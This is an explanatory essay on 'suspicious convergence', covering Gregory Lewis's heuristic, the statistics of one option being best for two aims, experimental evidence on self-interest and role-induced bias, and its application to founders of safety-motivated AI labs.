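# Suspicious convergence: when an AI strategy matches what its author already wanted

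## What is suspicious convergence, and where does the idea come from?

Suspicious convergence occurs when someone sets out to find what would be best and arrives at what they already wanted or were already doing, with no good explanation for the match. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. They use it as a rule of thumb for spotting conclusions that need a second look, though such conclusions can still be true.

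The term goes back to *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), an essay by Gregory Lewis, a doctor in the effective altruism movement. It opens with an invented conversation in which Oliver has just argued that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too.

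Lewis posted the essay on his blog on 24 January 2016, and the archive of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists his post under the same day. At least one online bibliography wrongly dates the essay to 16 August 2023, by which time the phrase was already part of the movement's vocabulary. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, including a May 2026 comment on a post about the AI company Anthropic.

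### Surprising, and also suspicious

The title has two adjectives because Lewis makes two claims. The first is that Oliver's match is *surprising*, because what is best for one aim is seldom best for another. For statistical reasons, this holds even when the two aims tend to go together. The claim is about operas and welfare, and it would be true even if Oliver were perfectly impartial.

The match is *suspicious* because it gives Eleanor reason to doubt how Oliver reached his conclusion. The opera may really come top on both lists, but that would be a rare coincidence. Oliver may instead love the opera and have gone looking for reasons to fund it, which is more common. So Eleanor should lean towards bias as the explanation for Oliver's claim, though he could be biased and still be right.

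Lewis's two adjectives, "surprising" and "suspicious", don't always apply together. One reader of his essay used it in a paper on climate policy, which asked whether rich countries should look for aid projects that are best for both the poor and the climate. The reader thought not, because such a project would probably be second-rate on both counts, and governments would do better to fund poverty reduction from one budget and, say, the protection of Brazilian rainforest from another. That argument depends only on how surprising it would be for one project to be best for both, not on anyone's private wishes. A man selling umbrellas in a downpour, on the other hand, has an obvious interest in telling you that you need one, but his advice isn't surprising, because the rain explains it just as well.

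The condition "with no good explanation" also excludes some cases. One of Lewis's examples is the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. In the comments, a reader recalled an argument that some of these advantages have a common source. Animals burn much of the energy they eat on moving and thinking, so feeding people on meat takes more land and water and causes more emissions than feeding them on plants. Animals also evolved to avoid being eaten, so they suffer when farmers use them for food. If that is right, it is no coincidence that the same diet is best for both animals and the environment. The same facts don't explain why it would also be best for health and taste, so that part of the match is still odd. Lewis did not object to a more modest claim, that the vegan diet is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse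 on taste.

Another commenter suggested judging such claims by their tone. Someone who had honestly discovered that the opera maximises human welfare should be amazed and say so, but Oliver presents it as unsurprising.

### Poor belief propagation

Eleanor would also like to avoid becoming Oliver, and Lewis offers her a warning sign, which he calls poor propagation. When people change their minds about something large, their opinions on closely related matters should shift too, and so, in most cases, should their plans. Suppose a woman has reasons for giving to a certain charity, then accepts a new consideration that bears heavily on where to give. If she keeps giving exactly as before and finds new reasons to support it, her original reasons were probably never what motivated her giving.

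Lewis found examples throughout his own movement, effective altruism. People who chose a career before they encountered the movement often stay in that career and explain why it is the best option, at least for them. He allows for personal fit and for the cost of retraining. Enthusiasts for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, want to live longer and also conclude that cryonics is among the best uses of charitable money. Others come to accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. They then conclude that the best way to help the far future is to fund the global poverty or animal welfare charities they already supported.

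He looks at this last case most closely. Defenders of the old cause point to some good it does by the new standard. For example, campaigns for animals weaken prejudice against other species, which may improve the far future. They add that working on the far future directly is very speculative. They tend to stop there, which Lewis takes as a sign of "motivated stopping". The benefits of poverty relief to people alive now are solid, but its effects on the far future are speculative too, and the defenders had not shown that they are any less speculative than direct work. Nor had they compared their cause with other indirect ways of improving the far future. The same coincidence appears in the choice of charities. If animal charities matter chiefly for the sake of the far future, one would expect to choose different ones from those chosen for the animals' sake, yet the recommended list hardly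 changes.

Some of the people Lewis had in mind could give a good explanation for the match. One commenter pointed to animal advocates who fear that a spacefaring humanity would spread suffering. For them, teaching people to care about animals is work on the far future. Lewis allows for such cases. He also grants that a person may reject the far-future argument, or may give more weight to the broad moral agreement that fighting tropical disease is good.

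A subtler reply came from the woman then running Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. She was deeply uncertain which cause was best, but people assumed that she favoured global poverty and kept inviting her to defend it. An audience can't easily tell someone filling an assigned role from someone rationalising. She added that people who always argue one side may come to believe it more than they otherwise would, so the role can itself create bias. Because outsiders have trouble telling the two apart, the warning sign is easier to use on oneself than on others, which is how Lewis mostly meant it.

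He also applied the idea to himself. He admitted that he had made the same kind of argument in support of global poverty as a cause, and said he was fairly confident that his decision to stay in medicine "doesn't really track the merits either". He noticed, too, that he had no good examples from people who worked on the far future, which he attributed either to his own bias or to a selection effect. Few people had heard of such causes in 2016, so fewer had had the chance to defend them badly.

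### Motivated reasoning and self-interest

Eleanor suspects Oliver of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, usually without the reasoner noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate to the question, while people who want a certain answer use the methods they consider most likely to yield it. But they can reach the answer they want only if they can build a justification for it that seems reasonable.

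The limit explains why Lewis's warning sign is that new reasons appear. A person who has accepted a weighty new consideration cannot easily ignore it. They need a respectable case for carrying on, so they come up with new reasons. Clever and well-read people can presumably do this most easily, since they can build a respectable case for more things.

None of this requires dishonesty. In *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, Epley and Gilovich (2016) describe how preferences influence what evidence people gather, how they process arguments and which memories they recall, and note that the resulting beliefs "feel objective". Oliver may be entirely sincere and still be biased.

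The interest behind the bias can be money, but it can also be status, identity, power, belonging or the enjoyment of one's work. Oliver, for example, earns nothing from the opera. Lewis lists vested interests, the wish to keep up certain relationships, and group loyalties among the things that move people apart from the evidence. A scientist who would hate to give up her field has a stake in its being good for the world, even if her salary is modest.

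### Older and newer relatives

The idea is much older than the term. Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that once people adopt an opinion, perhaps only because it pleases them, they draw in everything else to support it. The forerunner best known in Lewis's circle is a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to make the case for the box whose owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet, and only then fills the space above with every sign that favours B, leaving out the signs that favour A. However good those lines are, the conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs first and then writes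 down a probability, which would have been different if the signs had been different.

Yudkowsky applies this to private thinking. A driver who dreads the bill for fixing squealing brakes can find reasons why the car is fine, but the driver is really following the rule "never repair anything expensive", and the reasons don't make the brakes any safer. Yudkowsky warns readers against using the parable as a general way to dismiss opponents. One commenter thought it too stark, since people often hold their bottom line only tentatively. Someone who wants the answer to be 65, when an unbiased inquiry would give 45, might end at 55 if they argue in fairly good faith. Oliver's reasoning is probably closer to this than to the hired arguer's.

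Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a newer, related idea in *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025). "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it reaches an absurd conclusion while the reasoner feels brilliant. Buterin suggests judging a style of argument by how hard it would be to abuse it to defend something you had already decided on for other reasons. He compares this to falsifiability in science, the requirement that a theory rule something out: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." His examples come from effective altruism, AI and cryptocurrency.

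Lewis and Buterin are trying to catch the same failure, but Lewis's heuristic requires knowing what a person wanted before they started, while Buterin's test can be applied to an argument without knowing who wrote it. "This will be good for the far future" does badly on Buterin's test because supporters of almost any project can say it. A proof that a computer can check does very well, and a commenter on *The Bottom Line* had already remarked that this is one format the clever arguer cannot sabotage. Someone with a great deal at stake can therefore still be convincing if their style of argument leaves them little room to justify whatever they already wanted.

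Their remedies differ too. Lewis mostly recommends conversation in which people presume good faith and address arguments on their merits. Buterin would rather not rely on winning the argument in the moment, so he recommends holding firm moral principles that override slick reasoning and avoiding incentives that would distort one's judgement. He advises people who want to work on AI safety to refuse jobs at companies that are speeding up the most advanced autonomous AI.

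### Why the heuristic reached AI companies

That advice concerns frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and people who feared the technology helped to found all three. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, regarded AI as one of the gravest risks of the century. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and co-founded OpenAI later that year. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI set up Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. A safety-motivated lab is a frontier lab whose founders gave the danger of AI as a reason for building it themselves.

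Readers of Lewis's essay saw the connection themselves. Under the copy of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* on LessWrong, a site that Yudkowsky founded, one of them remarked that he had started the site partly to persuade people to fund research on safe AI, and that much of the reasoning on the site seemed to arrive at that conclusion whichever direction it set out from. The reader did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion. On the Effective Altruism Forum another reader proposed a new entry for the list of examples in Lewis's essay. It was the claim that building enormous language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, is "a good way of increasing AI capabilities" and "also the best thing for AI alignment and safety". (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.)

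The fit with Lewis's pattern is close, but it depends on the order of events. In Lewis's typical case, a person has a plan, meets a new consideration, and keeps the plan. The warning sign does not apply to a founder who had no stake in AI until the danger alarmed him and who then started a company because of it, since he changed his life to suit his beliefs. A researcher who was already building AI, came to think it might kill everyone, and concluded that she should keep building it is much closer to Oliver.

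## How often is one option the best for two different aims?

Oliver's claim about the opera would be unremarkable if impartial people often found that one option was best for two aims. To see how often they should, Lewis imagines a scatterplot in which each dot is an option, such as a charity, plotted by its scores for two aims, X and Y. If the aims are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, and the option with the highest X is no more likely than any other to have the highest Y. Lewis calls this no convergence. In strong convergence, the dots lie on a straight line, so the best option for X must also be the best for Y. Most real cases fall in between, with the dots in a tilted ellipse, and he calls these weak convergence.

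Lewis thinks weak convergence is typical of the aims that effective altruists care about. Kantians and utilitarians start from very different principles but mostly agree that assault, stealing and lying are bad, and what helps the world's poor generally helps the far future too. So when Eleanor learns that the opera is best for the arts, she should raise her estimate of how much it helps human welfare, but she still shouldn't expect it to be the best option for welfare.

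### Why the winners differ

The best option for one aim is often not the best for another, partly because people who push hard for one aim end up sacrificing the other. In the general population, fast runners also tend to throw far, because both depend on fitness. Elite athletes train for one or the other, so the best sprinters and the best throwers are different people. Lewis suspects that charities can specialise in the same way.

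Even without such trade-offs, chance would usually make the best option for one aim different from the best option for the other. Lewis had explained how in an earlier post, *Why the tails come apart* (2014), about why the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players, and why thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but do not play in the NBA. Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, that the two are unrelated, and that both follow a normal distribution (bell curve). Both are measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread. About 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, and about 2% are more than two above.

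Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. By Lewis's rough count, about 500 people will then be three above. The ten should be ordinary in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of them will typically be about 1.5 above average, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will typically be about 3 above average, for a total of 6. So the richest person probably comes from the less intelligent group, even though the average member of the more intelligent group is richer. This happens because there are far more very good candidates than top ones, and each has its own chance of being exceptional in some other respect.

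Two aims can look more opposed among shortlisted options than they are overall. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* pointed out that math and verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, are positively correlated across the country but negatively correlated within a single school, because a school tends to admit students with similar totals. The same may happen with strategies. Nobody shortlists an option that is poor for both aims, so among the options people debate, those that do very well on one aim may tend to do worse on the other.

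### A worked example

If the scores for both aims follow the normal distribution, it is possible to calculate how rare a double win is. Let the correlation between them, r, be 0.5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a straight line. That is a strong link by the standards of social science, though X then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in Y. (Lewis's post confused r with its square at this point, and a commenter corrected him.)

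Start with two options. Compare the gap between them on X with the gap between them on Y. These gaps also have a correlation of 0.5, and the same option wins on both if the gaps have the same sign. The probability of that is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.5, arcsin(r) is π/6, so the probability that the same option is best for both aims is 1/2 + 1/6, or two thirds. If the aims were unrelated, it would be one half. If Oliver had only two options to choose from, Eleanor would have no reason to be surprised that one was best for both.

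Now suppose there are 100 options. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern computes in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. When scores are normal and correlated, an option that scores x on X averages r × x on Y, with a variance of 1 − r² around that average. This standard rule appears as a lemma in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on search algorithms. With r = 0.5, the winner on X therefore averages 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.25, on Y.

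About 10.5% of a normal distribution lies above 1.25, so roughly ten of the other 99 options score higher than that on Y. But the X winner's score on Y varies around 1.25 with a standard deviation of nearly 0.9, and when it falls near the crowded middle of the distribution, dozens of options score higher. This raises the average number of options that beat it on Y to about 17.

To be first on Y as well, it has to beat all 99. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give an exact formula for this. They wanted to know how often two weather stations have their wettest day on the same date, which is the same problem with days in place of options. For n options, the chance that one of them tops both lists is

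n × E[F(X, Y)^(n−1)]

F(x, y) is the probability that a randomly drawn option scores below x on X and below y on Y. F is raised to the power n − 1 because an option tops both lists only if each of the other n − 1 options scores below it on both. E is the average over the option's possible scores, and the formula multiplies by n because any of the n options could be the double winner. With 100 options and r = 0.5, a double win is still unlikely, with a probability of about 0.11, but that is about ten times the 0.01 it would be if the aims were unrelated.

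| Options | Winner's average score on X | Its average score on Y (r = 0.5) | Chance that it is also first on Y (r = 0.5) | Correlation needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 67% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | about 29% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | about 11% | 0.91 |

The correlations in the last column come from simulations by Gwern. Even with ten options, the two aims have to be very closely correlated before there is a 50% chance that the same option is best for both.

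Eleanor can be much more confident of weaker claims. With 100 options and r = 0.5, the best option for X has about a 92% chance of being above average for Y, and roughly an even chance of being in the top tenth. If she knew nothing else about human welfare, the opera would be her best single guess, since it has an 11% chance of being best and the other options average about 0.9% each. But she usually does know something else, so Lewis recommends looking directly for what is good for Y, just as a coach picking a relay team should time the runners instead of measuring how far they throw. He makes an exception for things that are so hard to estimate directly that a related measure is more accurate.

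### When a double win is no surprise

The example also explains most of the conditions under which convergence would not surprise Lewis. One is having few options. If Oliver and Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face, giving to the opera would be best for almost any aim. Another is a high correlation between how well the options serve each aim. It isn't surprising when the best runner over 100 metres is also the best over 200, though it would be odd if the same person also threw the discus furthest.

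He adds another condition, heavy tails, which he credits to the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under the bell curve, as they are with wealth. But Dombry and colleagues point out that one option's chance of being best for both aims depends only on how the two sets of scores are linked. Stretching the scale of either score doesn't change any option's rank, so heavy tails don't help unless they come from something the two aims share. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* simulated such a case, with a very heavy-tailed factor and a little ordinary noise, and the highest factor score predicted the highest outcome very well. Lewis ran the code and explained that the factor varied so much that the noise hardly mattered.

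When extremes are linked in this way, the chance that one option is best for both aims can level off above zero as the number of options grows. With normally distributed scores, the chance keeps falling, and is roughly one in twenty for a thousand options at r = 0.5. It is hard to say which case is closer to the truth for charities or AI strategies. A problem that affects billions of people might score very highly for several aims at once because of its scale.

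A match is also less surprising if it concerns a broad class of options, or if several benefits have the same cause. Both points came up in the argument about veganism.

### Good for both, or best for both?

One commenter objected to Lewis's example of the vegan diet, supposedly best on four counts, because "vegan" covers many diets. One vegan diet might be best for animals, another for the environment and a third for taste, so the best diet would be vegan each time without being the same diet.

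Lewis agreed that this makes the match less surprising, especially if people divide diets into only a few types. But he thought that vegan diets were a minority of all possible diets, since there are many more ways to combine plant and animal foods than to eat plants alone. The more unrelated criteria there are, the less likely it is that vegan diets are best on all of them. Suppose that one diet in ten is vegan, that the best diet for animals is vegan, and that the other three criteria are unrelated to animal welfare and to each other. The chance that the best diets for the environment, health and taste are all vegan too is then one in a thousand.

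The criteria are somewhat related, since the inefficiency of raising animals for food links animal welfare with the environment. Even so, Lewis would not have been very surprised if the best diet for the environment included some animal products. He would have been even less surprised if the best diet for health did, and he was fairly confident that the tastiest diet would.

Another commenter, who was not vegan, found the insistence on taste suspicious in turn, because the most vegan dishes on the menu were their safest bet in an unfamiliar cuisine. A safe bet is a dish that is usually good, so this supports the claim that vegan food is tasty, but not that the tastiest food is vegan.

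A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar disagreement about eight years after Lewis published the essay, calling it one of the most "overweighted" in the site's history. The commenter pointed out that things that are good for one aim are often good for others. One of the best climate charities seems to be among the best for air pollution, deworming seems to help children's education, and meat grown from cells could help limit climate change.

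Another participant replied that these were co-benefits, meaning good side effects, and that the best option still changed with the aim. Switching from coal to gas cuts air pollution fifteenfold but carbon emissions only twofold. Removing sulphur from diesel may be the best measure against air pollution, but it does little for the climate. A funder who wants to reduce animal suffering would probably pay for chicken substitutes, depending on how much weight they give to chickens, while a funder worried about the climate would choose beef substitutes.

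The first commenter then conceded that the best option for one aim is very unlikely to be the best for another, and made a narrower claim. If there is good evidence that something is the best option for aim A and a strong one for aim B, people should expect it to be strong, or even the best, for a related aim C. This matters most when all direct work on C is speculative, as the commenter thought work on the far future was.

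A good record on two aims is evidence that an option will do well on a third, but it gives little reason to call the option the best. Suppose an option scores 2.5 on both A and B, and any two of the aims A, B and C have a correlation of 0.5. Its expected score on C is about 1.67, compared with 1.25 for an option known only to score 2.5 on A. But about five options in every hundred would still score above 1.67 on C.

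When two aims go together, it is therefore ordinary for an option to be good for both, but an option that is best for both needs a special explanation. Someone who cares about both aims would normally do better to choose the option with the highest total. In the example with 100 options, that option averages about 2.17 on each aim and is often not the best for either, whereas the winner on X averages 2.51 on X and 1.25 on the other aim. People who honestly weigh two aims should therefore usually end up with a compromise and be able to say what they gave up on each side, but Oliver gives up nothing.

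### What an AI founder has to claim

A researcher who would love to build advanced AI and also wants to prevent a catastrophe could defend founding a company by saying that it is the best thing she can do for safety. She would then be claiming that one option is the best for both of her aims. It would be a much more ordinary claim to say that founding the company is good for safety and that she also wants to do it.

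The ordinary claim is enough for most careers. A doctor who could do slightly more good in another job doesn't have to pretend otherwise. But the researcher thinks the technology might kill everyone, so she needs at least to believe that the world is safer with her company than without it. Her company must do more good than harm, even if it isn't the best possible plan, and showing that it has some benefits isn't enough to establish that.

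All the reassuring figures above are based on the assumption that what is good for X tends to be good for Y. If the AI projects that are most exciting and profitable tend to make the world less safe, for example by speeding up the technology, the correlation is negative. At a correlation of −0.5, her favourite of 100 options would average 1.25 standard deviations below the mean for safety and would have only about an 8% chance of being above average. She would then need a special explanation even if she claimed only that her favourite was good for both aims, not that it was the best for both.

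But she may have few options. A specialist in training large models who has become alarmed might see only five: stay with her employer, start a new lab, do safety research at a university or charity, advise a government, or campaign for a slowdown. With five options and r = 0.5, the one she likes best has about a 40% chance of also being the best for safety, so a match would be weak evidence of bias. Personal fit can also make one option the best for both aims, since people tend to enjoy what they are good at.

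However, the number of options depends on how she describes them. "Start a lab" is a broad class, like "eat a vegan diet". It includes a non-profit that studies other people's models, a company that deliberately stays behind the frontier, and a company that raises billions to lead it. If she concludes that the version that is best for safety also offers her the most money, prestige and interesting work, she has picked from a list much longer than five, so the coincidence is larger. She may also have listed only five options because she stopped looking when she found one she liked.

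## How strongly does self-interest bend judgement in experiments and in professional life?

If luck were the only cause, a match like Oliver's would be rare. But Eleanor's suspicion also depends on the claim that having a stake often changes what someone concludes. This is hard to check in ordinary life because people choose their stakes. A lawyer may take a client because she already believes him, and a chemist may join a drug company because he already thinks well of its drugs. The most useful experiments avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random.

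### Sides drawn by lot

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best known of these experiments, which turned a Texas lawsuit into a bargaining game. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a crash, and students in pairs played the two sides. Each read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew the other had too. Each guessed what a real judge had awarded on the same evidence, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and named the settlement a neutral person would call fair. They then had thirty minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they did not settle in time, the judge's award of $30,560 stood.

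The experimenters varied only when the students learned their side. Half of the 94 pairs learned it before reading the file, and the other half after reading it and making their guesses. Of the pairs who knew first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Autor (2006), in the MIT lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the design is based on the idea that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate you have already made.

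The gap is about thirteen pairs against three, so chance could have inflated it. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers in a laboratory. Knowing one's side before reading the file again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favoured there being no effect. They still judged the replication successful. They also found that students who knew their side gave more weight to the legal arguments that favoured it, and that this accounted for the whole drop in settlements. The bias in how people read the file therefore looks fairly solid, but how often it prevents a settlement is much less certain.

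*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a larger experiment that measured people's judgements directly. Over six semesters, 391 students at two leading American law schools acted out a Supreme Court hearing of a real insider-trading case as a classroom exercise. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played a justice. Afterwards they predicted in an anonymous survey who would win. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the justices and a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant.

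The gap between the two sides was 30 percentage points, give or take 11, and it was in the same direction in all six semesters. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. In one semester, students had their roles for five days, and the gap was nearly the same.

There is only one true probability that the government would have won that hearing, so when groups formed by lot give different answers on average, at least one group must be wrong. This lets Spamann measure bias even though nobody knows the true probability, but it doesn't show which side was biased. The defendant's lawyers may have judged the case perfectly while the government's lawyers were too hopeful. Spamann also notes that the gap doesn't mean everyone was biased, since it would fit a class in which 70% of the students had no bias.

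Self-interest also bends the judgement of people with practice in arguing both sides of a question. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at international competitions, where a draw decides which side of a motion each team must defend. Before the debates began, the debaters had already come to think that the facts favoured the side they had drawn, and had become more confident that their position was right. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers removed them.

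### Experts and the people who pay them

This kind of drift also appears among trained professionals, though their training is supposed to protect against it. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all scored the same offenders on two standard scales that estimate how dangerous a person is. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores.

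The largest difference that Murrie and colleagues found was 0.85 standard deviations, which means a typical expert on the prosecution's side gives an offender a higher score than about 80% of the experts on the other side do. The gaps were wider on the scale that requires more personal judgement, such as whether the offender lacks remorse, than on the one based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

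Real trials could not have shown this effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers look for experts they have reason to think will support their side, so a difference between the two sides' experts could come from who gets hired. In real courtrooms, selection and the effect found in the experiment probably both operate, so the total gap should be wider than in the experiment.

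After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores so that they could compare themselves with the other participants, but the experts still did not think they were biased. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the forensic psychologist Randy Otto describes the profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me."

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people knowingly shade their judgements to please a client or believe what they say. Participants valued a company that was up for sale, some of them as auditors for the buyer or the seller. They gave a public valuation, then a private estimate with a reward for objectivity. The private estimates also leaned towards the client, which suggests that the participants believed their public valuations. Bazerman and Moore had described an early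 version of the exercise with George Loewenstein in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. In that version, the private estimates of people auditing for the seller averaged about 30% above those of people auditing for the buyer.

Unlike real auditors, the participants had no long relationship with the client and no job to lose. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes moral seduction theory, which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The paper uses the theory to help explain a series of American financial scandals in which auditors had failed to act independently of the companies they audited. The theory fits the experiments, but scandals are a one-sided sample because people rarely investigate audits that went well.

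Self-interest also affects which safeguards people find reasonable. In a study described by Carnegie Mellon University, physicians and financial planners judged rules on conflicts of interest, and each group was harder to convince when the rules applied to its own profession. The team began the research after hearing doctors object to a hospital's new policy and wondering whether the objections would sound ridiculous if the policy applied to another profession. Loewenstein, one of the researchers, observed that medicine and finance have generally written their own rules.

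### Trying to remove the bias

Telling people about the bias does very little to reduce it. When Loewenstein and Linda Babcock explained it to players of the lawsuit game, the players expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. In two semesters, Spamann had half of the students read, just before making their predictions, that the exercise was over and that he wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with this reminder and 31 without it. The difference was well within chance, but he had too few students to rule out a moderate benefit.

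Paying people to be accurate doesn't help much either. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, had participants work on a criminal case as an intern for the prosecutor or the defence, and offered 100 euros for correctly predicting the court's ruling. The bias remained. If participants had been deliberately slanting their answers, the money should have tempted them to stop.

Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case did reduce the bias, at least in the laboratory. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the motorcycle case again with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. Before bargaining, half of the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses of theirs. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, against 35% of the rest.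 The plaintiff's guess about the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by less than $5,000 on average in the pairs who made lists, compared with almost $22,000 in the other pairs.

People told to be fair examine the same one-sided considerations more carefully, while the list makes them think of others they would otherwise have ignored. Lewis found that defenders of an old cause also failed to look for such considerations, because they stopped once they had one respectable argument.

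Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, ran an experiment with 468 law students from twelve American schools and gave some of them the same homework. It reduced the bias in their predictions of what a judge would do, but not in their opinions about what settlement would be fair. The opinions may have been harder to shift because, unlike predictions, they can't be clearly proved wrong. Students who disliked ambiguity and preferred any firm answer to none were more biased on both questions.

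The exercise has also failed with practising lawyers working on real cases. The researchers suspected that people with more invested in the outcome resist it more. Experience doesn't seem to help either. Stark and Milyavsky describe a 2008 study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants did worse at trial than if they had accepted the other side's last offer. The defendants' mistakes were rarer but far more expensive, averaging about $1.1 million against $43,000 for plaintiffs. Lawyers with long careers or degrees from better law schools did no better than the rest.

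Some of those mistakes must have been bad luck, since a sensible decision to go to trial can still end in a loss. The study also covers only disputes that did not settle, so it overrepresents stubborn parties. But luck doesn't explain why years of practice made no difference. Lawyers find it easier to blame the judge for a loss than their own judgement, which makes it harder for them to learn from verdicts.

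### Evidence from the field

Outside the laboratory, the stakes are larger but causes are harder to separate. With a colleague, Babcock and Loewenstein surveyed teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, a study they review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997). Both sides look at what comparable districts pay when they negotiate, so the researchers asked each side which districts it considered comparable. The districts on the unions' lists paid teachers on average about $700 a year more than those on the boards' lists, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Autor's notes mention two doubts. The negotiators may have chosen their lists for tactical reasons without believing in them, and some third factor could cause both the disagreement and the strikes.

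Medicine has by far the most data. The 2017 edition of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that the product worked and half reached a favourable conclusion, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate in quality and for the second as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects and could not tell whether sponsored studies differed from others in that respect.

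Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for assigning patients to treatments fairly and following them up, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. If the sponsored studies are biased, the bias must enter at points that the checks miss. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, lists what a sponsor can influence, starting with how researchers frame the question (Medical Xpress, 2017). For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival drug in an otherwise flawless trial.

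Part of the pattern may also be innocent. Companies presumably pay for large trials mainly when earlier results were promising, so their studies should succeed more often. But the Cochrane review also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. The choice of which trials to fund can't explain this, because conclusions are interpretations of data already collected.

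Stock analysts offer a similar case, because the banks that help companies first sell shares to the public also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, examined American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the bank that had managed a sale issued about 50% more recommendations to buy the shares than analysts at other firms. The shares they recommended also did worse than the ones outsiders recommended, both before and after the advice came out. If the banks' analysts had recommended more shares because they knew their clients better, their recommendations should have done at least as well.

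Some of these analysts did not believe their own advice. In 2002, New York investigators published emails in which a star analyst at Merrill Lynch privately disparaged companies that the bank was recommending to the public. Ten large firms later paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges over conflicts of interest. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar looked for such insincerity on a large scale by comparing analysts' recommendations, which small investors follow, with their earnings forecasts, which professionals read more closely. Analysts who were sincerely too optimistic should have been so in both. Many analysts with conflicts of interest were too optimistic in their recommendations but not in their forecasts, so they apparently did not believe what they recommended.

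Field studies therefore mix at least three groups: people who choose their side because they believe in it, people who knowingly slant what they say, and people whose beliefs have shifted without their noticing. Lewis's heuristic concerns the last group. The experiments that assign sides at random and reward accurate private judgements are better evidence that this group is large than the field studies are, even though the sums involved are tiny.

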